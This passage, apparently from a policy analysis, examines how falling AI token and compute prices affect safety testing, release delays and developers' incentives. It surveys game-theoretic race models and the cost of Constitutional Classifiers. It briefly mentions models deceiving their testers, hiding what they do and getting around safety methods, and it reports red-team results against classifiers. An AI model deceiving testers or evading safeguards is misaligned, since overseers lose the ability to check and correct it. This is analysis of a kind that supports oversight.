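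But a company that adds a month of testing to every model can still release just as many by testing one while it trains the next. Each model then reaches customers a month later. If prices fall fivefold a year, that delay lowers the market price of the model's abilities by about 13%. A developer that had to match the market price would lose about a fifth of its gross profit per token if its gross margin were 60%, and about two fifths if it were 30%. In this case, a faster price decline does raise the cost in dollars, because every model the developer sells is a month late. Leading developers can usually charge more than the cheapest seller of similar abilities, which reduces the loss.

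### How long testers get

The best-known report of shrinking test periods is a Financial Times investigation from April 2025, summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had only days. They described less thorough work and too few resources, and attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

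Outside testers had similar complaints in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Some bigger tests were too expensive because they needed more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said test periods were short and access was poor because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

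Published records show a less regular pattern. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model gathered most of the entries, and the compiler spot-checked and corrected them. In the table, AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute and SecureBio is a biosecurity organization.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Period before release |
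|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Several | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | At most 7 days |
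| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

From late 2024, the testing periods range from a few days to three weeks, with no clear trend. METR's two or three weeks with o3 also seem to conflict with the Financial Times report of only days, though different testers may have had very different access. Many developers disclosed nothing, so the list may be unrepresentative. It also provides little information about testing by the developers' own staff, who can work on a model for months.

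Nearly all of these periods are short by published standards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most serious risks. Only the testing period for GPT-5 came close. METR got access four weeks before release and worked on the model for three. The testing company Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that proper experiments would take too long.

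### Is price the reason for the hurry?

Falling prices are only one possible reason for faster releases and short test periods. Developers may also be getting better at making models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Faster research both shortens the selling period and lowers prices, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

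AI-assisted research can't explain the whole change, because release gaps had already halved between 2024 and 2025. *The Release Clock* points out that developers used to save their improvements for one big annual model and now release small upgrades as they go, which probably accounts for some of the halving. A small upgrade may also need less new testing, so a week of testing it isn't necessarily worse than a month of testing a larger change.

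The timing gives little support to the idea that the price war shortened safety testing. METR's week with GPT-4.5 came more than a year before American developers began undercutting each other's prices. SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5 lasted only eight days, even though OpenAI was raising its top price at the time. The people quoted in the Financial Times account blamed the need to keep up with rivals' new models and did not mention prices. Competition to have the best model can rush testing whatever the price. The longer decline in the price of a given level of capability might still have contributed, since it was under way throughout.

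Better evidence would come from the dates on which each model finished training, entered safety testing and went on sale. Researchers could compare the time between these dates before and after a sudden price cut by an outsider, such as DeepSeek's 75% cut in May 2026. If price pressure shortens testing, the time between training and release should have dropped after the cut for cheap models that competed directly with DeepSeek's, and much less for flagships. If it dropped equally for both, the race for the lead or better testing tools would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would also have to account for the size of each upgrade. Developers hold most of these dates and haven't published them.

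Developers do delay releases when the law makes them risky. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report on 375 releases from 2018 to May 2026, found that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in Britain. It attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Such delays became rarer over time, and there were none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Rising delay costs could be one reason, but the report also suggests that clearer rules and more experienced legal departments may have helped. Delaying a model in one region also costs much less than holding it back everywhere.

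### Delays that developers have accepted

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how, in February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company stops while the others continue. The change came before the price war and concerned competition to build better models.

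Despite the ongoing price war, Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company's chief executive described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out rules for the whole industry and steps that Anthropic was taking alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's other voluntary steps included pausing model launches.

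Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An upper estimate of what a six-week delay would cost Anthropic supports that: about $3 billion in a quarter like the third, when its revenue was $17.0 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, and at that rate of growth, revenue is about 17% lower six weeks earlier. The estimate assumes that all the growth came from new models and that the delay pushed all of it back.

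The true cost is probably much lower. Existing models still attract customers, and a company short of computing capacity can use chips that aren't training a new model to serve those customers. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post, a reader asked whether the pause might fall at a natural point in the development cycle, with Anthropic using the time to finish models it had already pretrained. Outsiders can't rule that out, though another reader replied that employees could easily expose a fake pause.

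Investors did not seem alarmed. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that the delay was cheap, because part of the news was already public. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of a new model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus had also warned that safety measures might slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

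Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The company can still sell the model during those two weeks, so the wait slows its research but doesn't reduce its sales. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the period hopelessly inadequate.

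The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would postpone advances in AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

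Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers lose little because they can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree, but they don't independently confirm each other because both depend on the same forecasting model, whose inputs are very uncertain.

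If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's training delay may shorten its lead by much less than six weeks. The delay could still be worthwhile for safety, because better protection against theft is valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But a company's willingness to postpone one training run is weak evidence that it would hold back a finished model for a month while a competitor sells an equally good one.

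*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that boards ask for the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including ongoing computing bills and promises to customers. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its purchase and lease commitments come to about $17 billion for 90 days, or 13% of its cash, and its existing models would still bring in revenue. For a company this rich, losing ground to rivals is a bigger obstacle than the expense.

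### Why an agreed delay costs each developer less

While developers were cutting prices in 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support international work on the tools for a joint slowdown. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

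A joint delay affects T in the formula differently from a lone delay. A developer that waits alone loses the start of its selling period and gains no time at the end, because its rivals' models still arrive on schedule. If all developers wait, the rivals' models arrive later too, so each model becomes outdated later. In the earlier example, with a six-month selling period and prices falling fivefold a year, waiting alone for one month costs a developer $94 million. An agreed one-month delay costs about $4 million in lost interest, if the fall in prices comes entirely from rivals that also wait.

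A developer that cares about more than profit faces a similar asymmetry. One reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with invented odds. If Anthropic thinks the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Stopping together avoids this because nobody takes over the lead. The argument depends on each company's opinion of its rivals, and several companies may each believe they are the careful one.

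Any member of such an agreement would gain by quietly breaking it, since it could take the others' customers while they wait. So Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, to verify what each company is doing. Anthropic has accepted such evaluators. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as a refusal to do the rest of the plan alone, and the later training delay and 14-day rule are only small exceptions.

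Agreements among competitors to wait also raise a problem for customers. If every selling period grew from six months to seven, a model earning a steady $100 million a month would bring in $700 million instead of $600 million. Developers might then want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Competition law exists partly to prevent such deals between rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A rule set by a public authority would carry less of this risk than a private deal.

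The saving also depends on which developers join. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than that lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The lead is long enough to protect the most capable American models during a one-month delay, since they compete mainly with one another. It gives little protection to models like Luna, whose customers can already switch to a cheap Chinese open-weight model. If American developers agreed to delay models like these by a month, prices would keep falling in the meantime, and the delay would cost each developer almost as much as waiting alone.

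## What models of AI competition predict when compute gets cheaper

A developer deciding how long to test a model has to guess what its rivals will do, and their best choices depend on its own. Game theory analyzes such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own. Since 2013 researchers have built several game-theoretic models in which AI developers trade safety against speed. Some include the price of compute, the chip time used to train, test and run AI models. Cheaper compute is one reason token prices fall, and it helps both safety work and capability work, so its effect on safety isn't obvious.

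### A race without prices

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

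Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety, if that number is above one. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

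If the teams know one another's capabilities, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e equal to 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%. Extra rivals don't always add risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

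This model leaves out spending, so cheaper compute can matter only by changing the other quantities. For example, if it helps followers catch up, the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. These results fit the idea that competition itself makes people take risks, but they are weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

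### When cheaper compute makes the race less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a price. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and uses an amount x for safety and y for performance. These produce

performance: p = B × y^β

safety: s = A × x^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponent β is the percentage gain in performance from 1% more performance compute, and α is the percentage gain in s from 1% more safety compute. The exponent θ measures the tradeoff between safety and performance. If performance rises by 1% and safety compute stays the same, s falls by about θ percent.

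Developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each wins with a probability q equal to its share of everyone's total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. The probability σ that nobody does is therefore the product of their separate probabilities, which for two developers at 90% is 81%. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer a further d. Each one maximizes

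σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

The main result is that with identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ > α/β. To see where this comes from, put the performance equation into the safety equation:

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × x^α × y^(−θβ)

If x and y both grow by a factor c, the odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α = β = 0.5, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and the threshold for θ is 1. In that case, for a developer with a 90% probability of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1), doubling both inputs when θ is 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, or 1.19, and raises the probability to 91.5%. When θ is 1.5, doubling them multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, and lowers the probability to 88.3%.

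This assumes that developers respond to cheaper compute by increasing both inputs equally. Whether they do follows from how much they want to spend on each. A developer stops buying compute for either use when one more unit adds no more to its payoff than it costs, which gives

spending on safety: rx = ασ(q + d) ÷ (1 + s)

spending on performance: ry = βσ × [q(1 − q) − θ(q + d) ÷ (1 + s)]

The price r does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. With identical developers, q is always one divided by the number of developers, and σ depends only on s. So if safety stayed the same, each developer's dollar spending on each use would too, and halving the price would double both x and y. But doubling both leaves safety the same only if θ = α/β, so at any other value of θ, safety has to change when the price does.

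With two developers and α = β = 0.5, the odds of safety change in the direction given by the scaling factor, but the size of the change can be quite different. Suppose that the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize (d = 1) and that the odds of safety start at 9 to 1. Under the spending equations, halving the price of compute raises the odds by about 12% if θ is 0.5, compared with 19% under simple scaling. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by only about 2% instead of 16%, because developers shift money from performance to safety as the danger grows. Cheaper compute may therefore reduce safety only slightly in this model, even if θ is above the threshold.

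Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model by hand, so they used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters and checked that each claim held. Their other results therefore held in the cases they tested but are not proven.

### What the tradeoff measures

θ determines how much more safety compute a developer needs to double performance without adding risk. With α = β = 0.5, doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute. Keeping the odds of safety constant takes 2^(θ/α) times as much safety compute, which is twice as much if θ is 0.5, four times if it is 1 and eight times if it is 1.5. Above the threshold, a developer has to devote a growing share of its compute to safety just to keep the risk constant, which competition makes it unwilling to do.

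The value of θ probably differs between kinds of harm. It may be low or even negative where customers will only buy a product that is both capable and safe, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of self-driving cars. It may be high where capability itself creates the danger, as when a model becomes good enough at planning to deceive its testers.

No published evidence establishes a precise value for θ. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2021 and 2022 in which results on some safety benchmarks improved with compute along a power law, as their equations assume. In one of those studies, models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. That is some reason to think α and β are close, which would put the threshold near 1. But it doesn't show how much safety work a more capable model needs, and no benchmark measures the odds of avoiding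 a disaster. Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting around certain safety methods suggests that θ is above zero for that type of risk, but doesn't show whether it is above 1.

A developer could estimate θ for narrower failures. It could train models of several sizes, measure how much safety training each needs to lower the success rate of attacks on its safeguards to the same level, and compare the growth in safety compute with the growth in training compute. The estimate might not hold for later models, because θ could rise once models can hide what they are doing.

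### Cheap compute for one developer

The results so far assume that every developer pays the same price for compute. In practice, cloud companies give some developers better terms than others, and a government could do the same on purpose. If only one developer's compute gets cheaper, a small discount can lower safety when θ is high, for the reasons above. But as that developer's price approaches zero, the probability of avoiding a disaster approaches 100% in every case that Jensen and colleagues tested. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it wins easily and can use its cheap compute for safety.

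This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a better AI model earned a developer more even without competitors, the developer would keep spending on performance. The result also effectively creates a monopoly, and the economic model leaves out what a monopolist might charge or do with its power.

Governments are more likely to offer a moderate subsidy, whose effect depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues considered two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and halved the price of compute for one or both. When θ is very high, subsidizing neither is safest. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing the stronger developer is best, because a wider lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker developer is better than subsidizing the stronger one, because a wider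 gap would push the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

In the model, subsidizing the more careful of two developers is the safer policy only under narrow conditions. If "careful" means believing that safety is expensive to achieve, the subsidy should go to the careful developer when the two hold very different beliefs about that expense and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer, subsidizing the other developer can be safer. When any developer can cause a disaster, the careful one may not be the better choice even if their beliefs differ greatly.

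If "careful" means expecting a larger loss from a disaster, it is often better to subsidize the less careful developer. That developer gives up more safety when it falls behind, so a subsidy that puts it ahead makes it somewhat safer, while its more careful rival gives up little safety from being behind.

A developer that receives any of these subsidies can spend the compute on performance instead of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheap compute in return for a promised level of safety. Someone would have to check that the developer kept the promise, and an authority able to do that might do better to require that level of safety directly.

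### How a price war changes the prize

Developers are also cutting the prices they charge customers. None of these race models includes this competition, but a price war should change what a developer gains by winning. In the Jensen model, the compute price r and the disaster cost d affect behavior only through their sizes relative to the prize, so halving the prize has the same effect as doubling both. If the compute price also halves, r returns to its original size relative to the prize, but d is still twice as large. Identical developers then choose more safety, provided that θ isn't negative.

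That conclusion depends on d, the developer's loss in a disaster. A price war doesn't reduce legal penalties or harm to the developer's own staff, but it does reduce future profits. If d consists mostly of those profits, it shrinks along with the prize, and the developer's incentives don't change. Because lower profits reduce both the reward for racing and part of the loss from a disaster, they can lead a developer to invest either more or less in safety.

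Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two kinds of profit. The first is a business worth B, which each of the model's three developers has if no catastrophe occurs. The second is a prize Π, which goes only to the developer that wins commercial leadership. Each developer decides what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one developer ruins all three.

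Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which developers at full speed go from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan sets the value of an early lead so that this speed is the equilibrium when Π is three times B. A common rule that maximized the developers' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, but the direction in which they move is informative:

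| Change | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Π = 3B | 50% | 75% |
| The prize for leading falls by two thirds | 8% | 49% |
| The ordinary business value B falls by two thirds | 95% | 81% |

If price competition mainly reduces the extra profit from being first (Π), the race slows down. If it mainly reduces the profit a developer could count on without being first (B), being first becomes relatively more valuable and the race speeds up. OpenAI's pricing in 2026 looks more like a fall in B than in Π, with the deepest cuts on its small Luna models and a higher price for its best model. But lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profits, and both kinds of profit may have grown with the market.

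Gan also varies how fast compute grows, but resets the value of an early lead in those runs so that developers again spend 50% of their compute on research. The runs therefore can't show whether cheaper compute would speed up the race. In Gan's results on safety research, if each month of that research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. It falls only to 66% because developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder. A cheaper or better safety technique therefore loses about a quarter of its benefit.

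Falling prices have a clearer effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, and improvement itself costs nothing. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

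When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can hold back out of self-interest, without an agreement or law. In between, both outcomes are possible, and what each firm expects of the other can decide which occurs. A higher discount rate makes racing more likely, as do falling prices that steadily erode both firms' profits whatever the firms do. The reputation models show the same effect.

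Faster safety progress favors holding back, so cheaper compute could help if it speeds up safety research more than capability research. This condition resembles the one on θ, because in both models the outcome depends on whether safety can keep up with performance.

### Whether extra resources go to safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. They find that giving every firm more resources always makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk.

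Below the critical number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, each firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, that this happens because a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

If a fall in compute prices works like an increase in every firm's resources, this model predicts that it makes a concentrated industry safer and a crowded one more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues' threshold for identical developers depends only on technology, not on the number of developers. The two models therefore imply different policies. A tax on compute would help if θ is the problem. If the problem is the number of firms, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that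 they can afford both safety and capability. Gan's results also favor having fewer developers. Two developers use 11% of their compute for capability research, three use 50%, and four reach the model's ceiling of 95%.

It is hard to say where the actual industry stands, because nobody has estimated the critical number of firms and a developer's resources depend on investors as well as chip prices. Cheaper compute may also change the number of competitors, so a concentrated industry might not stay concentrated.

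### Routine accidents and the companies that pay for them

Most AI failures are much smaller than the disasters in these models. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses customers or pays a fine. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of harm. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing client companies. Events happen in this order:

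1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect for training the model.
2. It bargains with each client over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and the more they sell, the lower their prices.

A client's cost for each unit it sells, before paying for the model, is

a + b ÷ D^η

where D is the effective amount of safety data, b is the cost of the accidents that data can prevent, and η describes how quickly more data prevents them. The constant a covers production and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent. If the client collects k examples and the provider n, then D = k + n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a client's business less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth as much as 100 from the client.

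A client adds data until another example costs as much as it saves. As long as clients add any, this gives

D = (ηbG ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + η))

where λ is the cost of an example and G is the profit that a client loses for each unit of extra production cost.

Competition among clients raises G. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies. That is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five clients whose products are fairly close substitutes, and η equal to 0.5, each client uses about 76% more safety data than would maximize the industry's combined profit. (Tsoy measures substitutability from 0 to 1, and these examples set it at 0.5.)

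More competitors don't always lead to more safety. With five clients, each sells less than it would with only one competitor, so it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of data and uses about 22% less data.

The provider pays nothing when a client's chatbot causes an accident, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because clients will pay more for a safer model. It may invest too little because it collects the data before negotiating fees, and the clients then keep part of the benefit. If the provider captures half of the benefit through a flat subscription fee, ρ is 0.5, and clients still add their own data, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. It collects even less if it charges per token, because a per-token fee raises the clients' unit costs and so reduces their profits more than a flat fee that brings in the same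 revenue. The clients would gain as a group by paying the provider to collect more data, but each of them negotiates alone.

### What cheaper serving does to routine accidents

The cost of serving the model, w, enters through the clients' sales. When w falls, clients can sell more, and each accident prevented per thousand sales saves them more money. The formula for D then grows in proportion to

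(1 − a − w)^(1/(1 + η))

where 1 is the highest price that any customer would pay. If a is 0.3, η is 0.5 and the serving cost drops tenfold from 0.2 to 0.02, clients use 23% more safety data. Another tenfold fall adds less than 2%, because serving is by then a tiny part of the cost. Cheaper serving therefore encourages safety spending in this model, but the effect runs out.

All of that increase comes from the clients. As long as they add their own data, an extra example from the provider only saves them from collecting some themselves. That saving doesn't depend on how much they sell, so the provider has no reason to change what it does when serving gets cheaper. It responds only if it already supplies so much data that clients add none.

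More safety spending doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. In the same example, sales grow by 36% after the first tenfold fall, while preventable accidents per sale drop by only about 10%, so the total number of preventable accidents rises by about 23%. Customers also get more use out of the product.

In an appendix, Tsoy applies the model to price competition from rival providers and open-weight models, which give clients a better alternative if negotiations fail. The provider has to accept a lower fee, but it still captures the same share of each additional dollar of value it creates for clients. Falling fees therefore reduce its profit but not its incentive to invest in collecting safety data.

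Tsoy only sketches this extension, and it depends on clients finding it hard to switch. If switching is effortless, the fee falls to the cost of serving the client, and the provider can't recover what it spent on data. The assumption may fail for coding tools, where switching is already easy. It is more likely to hold for a bank that has spent months testing one model. A client that moves to an open-weight model also generally ends up with less safety data, because it loses the provider's contribution.

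A government can change these incentives through liability or minimum standards. Moving existing liability from clients to the provider has no effect, because the provider raises its fee to cover it. Holding the provider liable for additional harm raises safety investment if data could prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, the liability mainly raises the product's price, which reduces sales and can also reduce safety spending.

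In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety investment as long as the companies stay in the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak standard can lower it. Both models have a general provider and a specialist that adapts the provider's product, but Tsoy points out that the 2025 model has a different cost function and no direct competition among clients. The disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on either prediction.

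### Which harms the models describe

The models make different predictions largely because they describe different harms.

| Model | Harm | Who bears it in the model | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Disaster caused by the winner | All the teams | No prices; less safety if the leader's lead shrinks |
| Jensen and colleagues | Disaster caused by any developer, or only by the winner | All the developers | Less safety if θ > α/β |
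| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | Everyone | Less risk with few firms, more with many |
| Tsoy | Frequent, limited accidents | Client companies | More safety investment, possibly more accidents |

Tsoy's assumptions fit errors such as wrong answers and offensive replies, which happen often enough for a client to notice a pattern, cost the client money, and reliably become rarer with more data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A developer can't collect many examples of losing control of an AI and use them to make it rarer, and a fine imposed afterwards may no longer matter to anyone. The model therefore gives no reason to expect the market to manage such risks.

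The race models suit harms that would ruin the whole industry, because every developer would share the loss and no developer could try again. Even for these harms, developers consider only their own losses. The models also either treat compute as the only thing developers buy or leave out costs altogether, but safety work also needs experts and time.

An attack on a hospital by a criminal using AI fits neither group. It doesn't end the race, so developers don't face a shared disaster. For the model's ordinary business customers, b is close to zero, and when b is zero, the clients' formula gives zero safety data at any serving cost. Cheaper AI can't raise spending to prevent this kind of harm through the market Tsoy describes unless a law or a court first makes someone pay for the harm.

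## Which safety costs fall along with prices

Expert testers, laboratory trials and security staff don't get cheaper when token prices fall, so a developer's safety costs fall in a price war only to the extent that safety work is automated.

### Filters that check each request

The best-measured per-token safety cost is that of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that monitor requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve a model. It also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic noted that this was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

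A later version adds only about 1% to the compute for serving Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its development in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first had a single classifier judge each answer together with the request, which made the safeguard harder to defeat but increased its compute use by half. They then screened the traffic with a classifier that needs less compute and passed only about a tenth of it to the more demanding one. In the final version, a probe does the first screening. It applies a simple formula to internal calculations the model already performs, so it adds almost no compute.

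| Version | Cost relative to the older design | Share of production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% of requests to the final 0.05%. But the older design in the table refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

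The cheaper filter may also be stronger. Human testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, so the lower count could be luck.

The saving came from better filter design. Cheaper chips lower the cost of the filter and the model it guards by the same proportion, so on their own they would have left the overhead at 23.7%. The lower overhead matters most to developers with thin margins. A developer that charges $2 per million tokens and pays $1.60 to serve them has 40 cents left. The early filter would cost 38 of those cents, and the later one less than two.

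The overhead is probably larger for cheap models. Nearly all of the final version's cost comes from its second classifier, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. On a model that costs a twentieth as much to serve as Opus 4, the same classifier would add about 20% to the serving cost. The developer could switch to a smaller classifier, but the smaller one that Cunningham and colleagues tested let more attacks through.

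### Automated testing and research

Some of the work behind safety testing now costs very little. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to check benchmark tasks for defects, at an average cost of about 60 cents a task, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark. Each audit reread between 100,000 and 600,000 cached tokens, which cost 5 to 30 cents at Opus 4.7's rate. The same rereading would cost 2 to 12 cents at Opus 5.5's rate for cached input, so the price war directly lowers the cost of this kind of work.

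AI agents can also do alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

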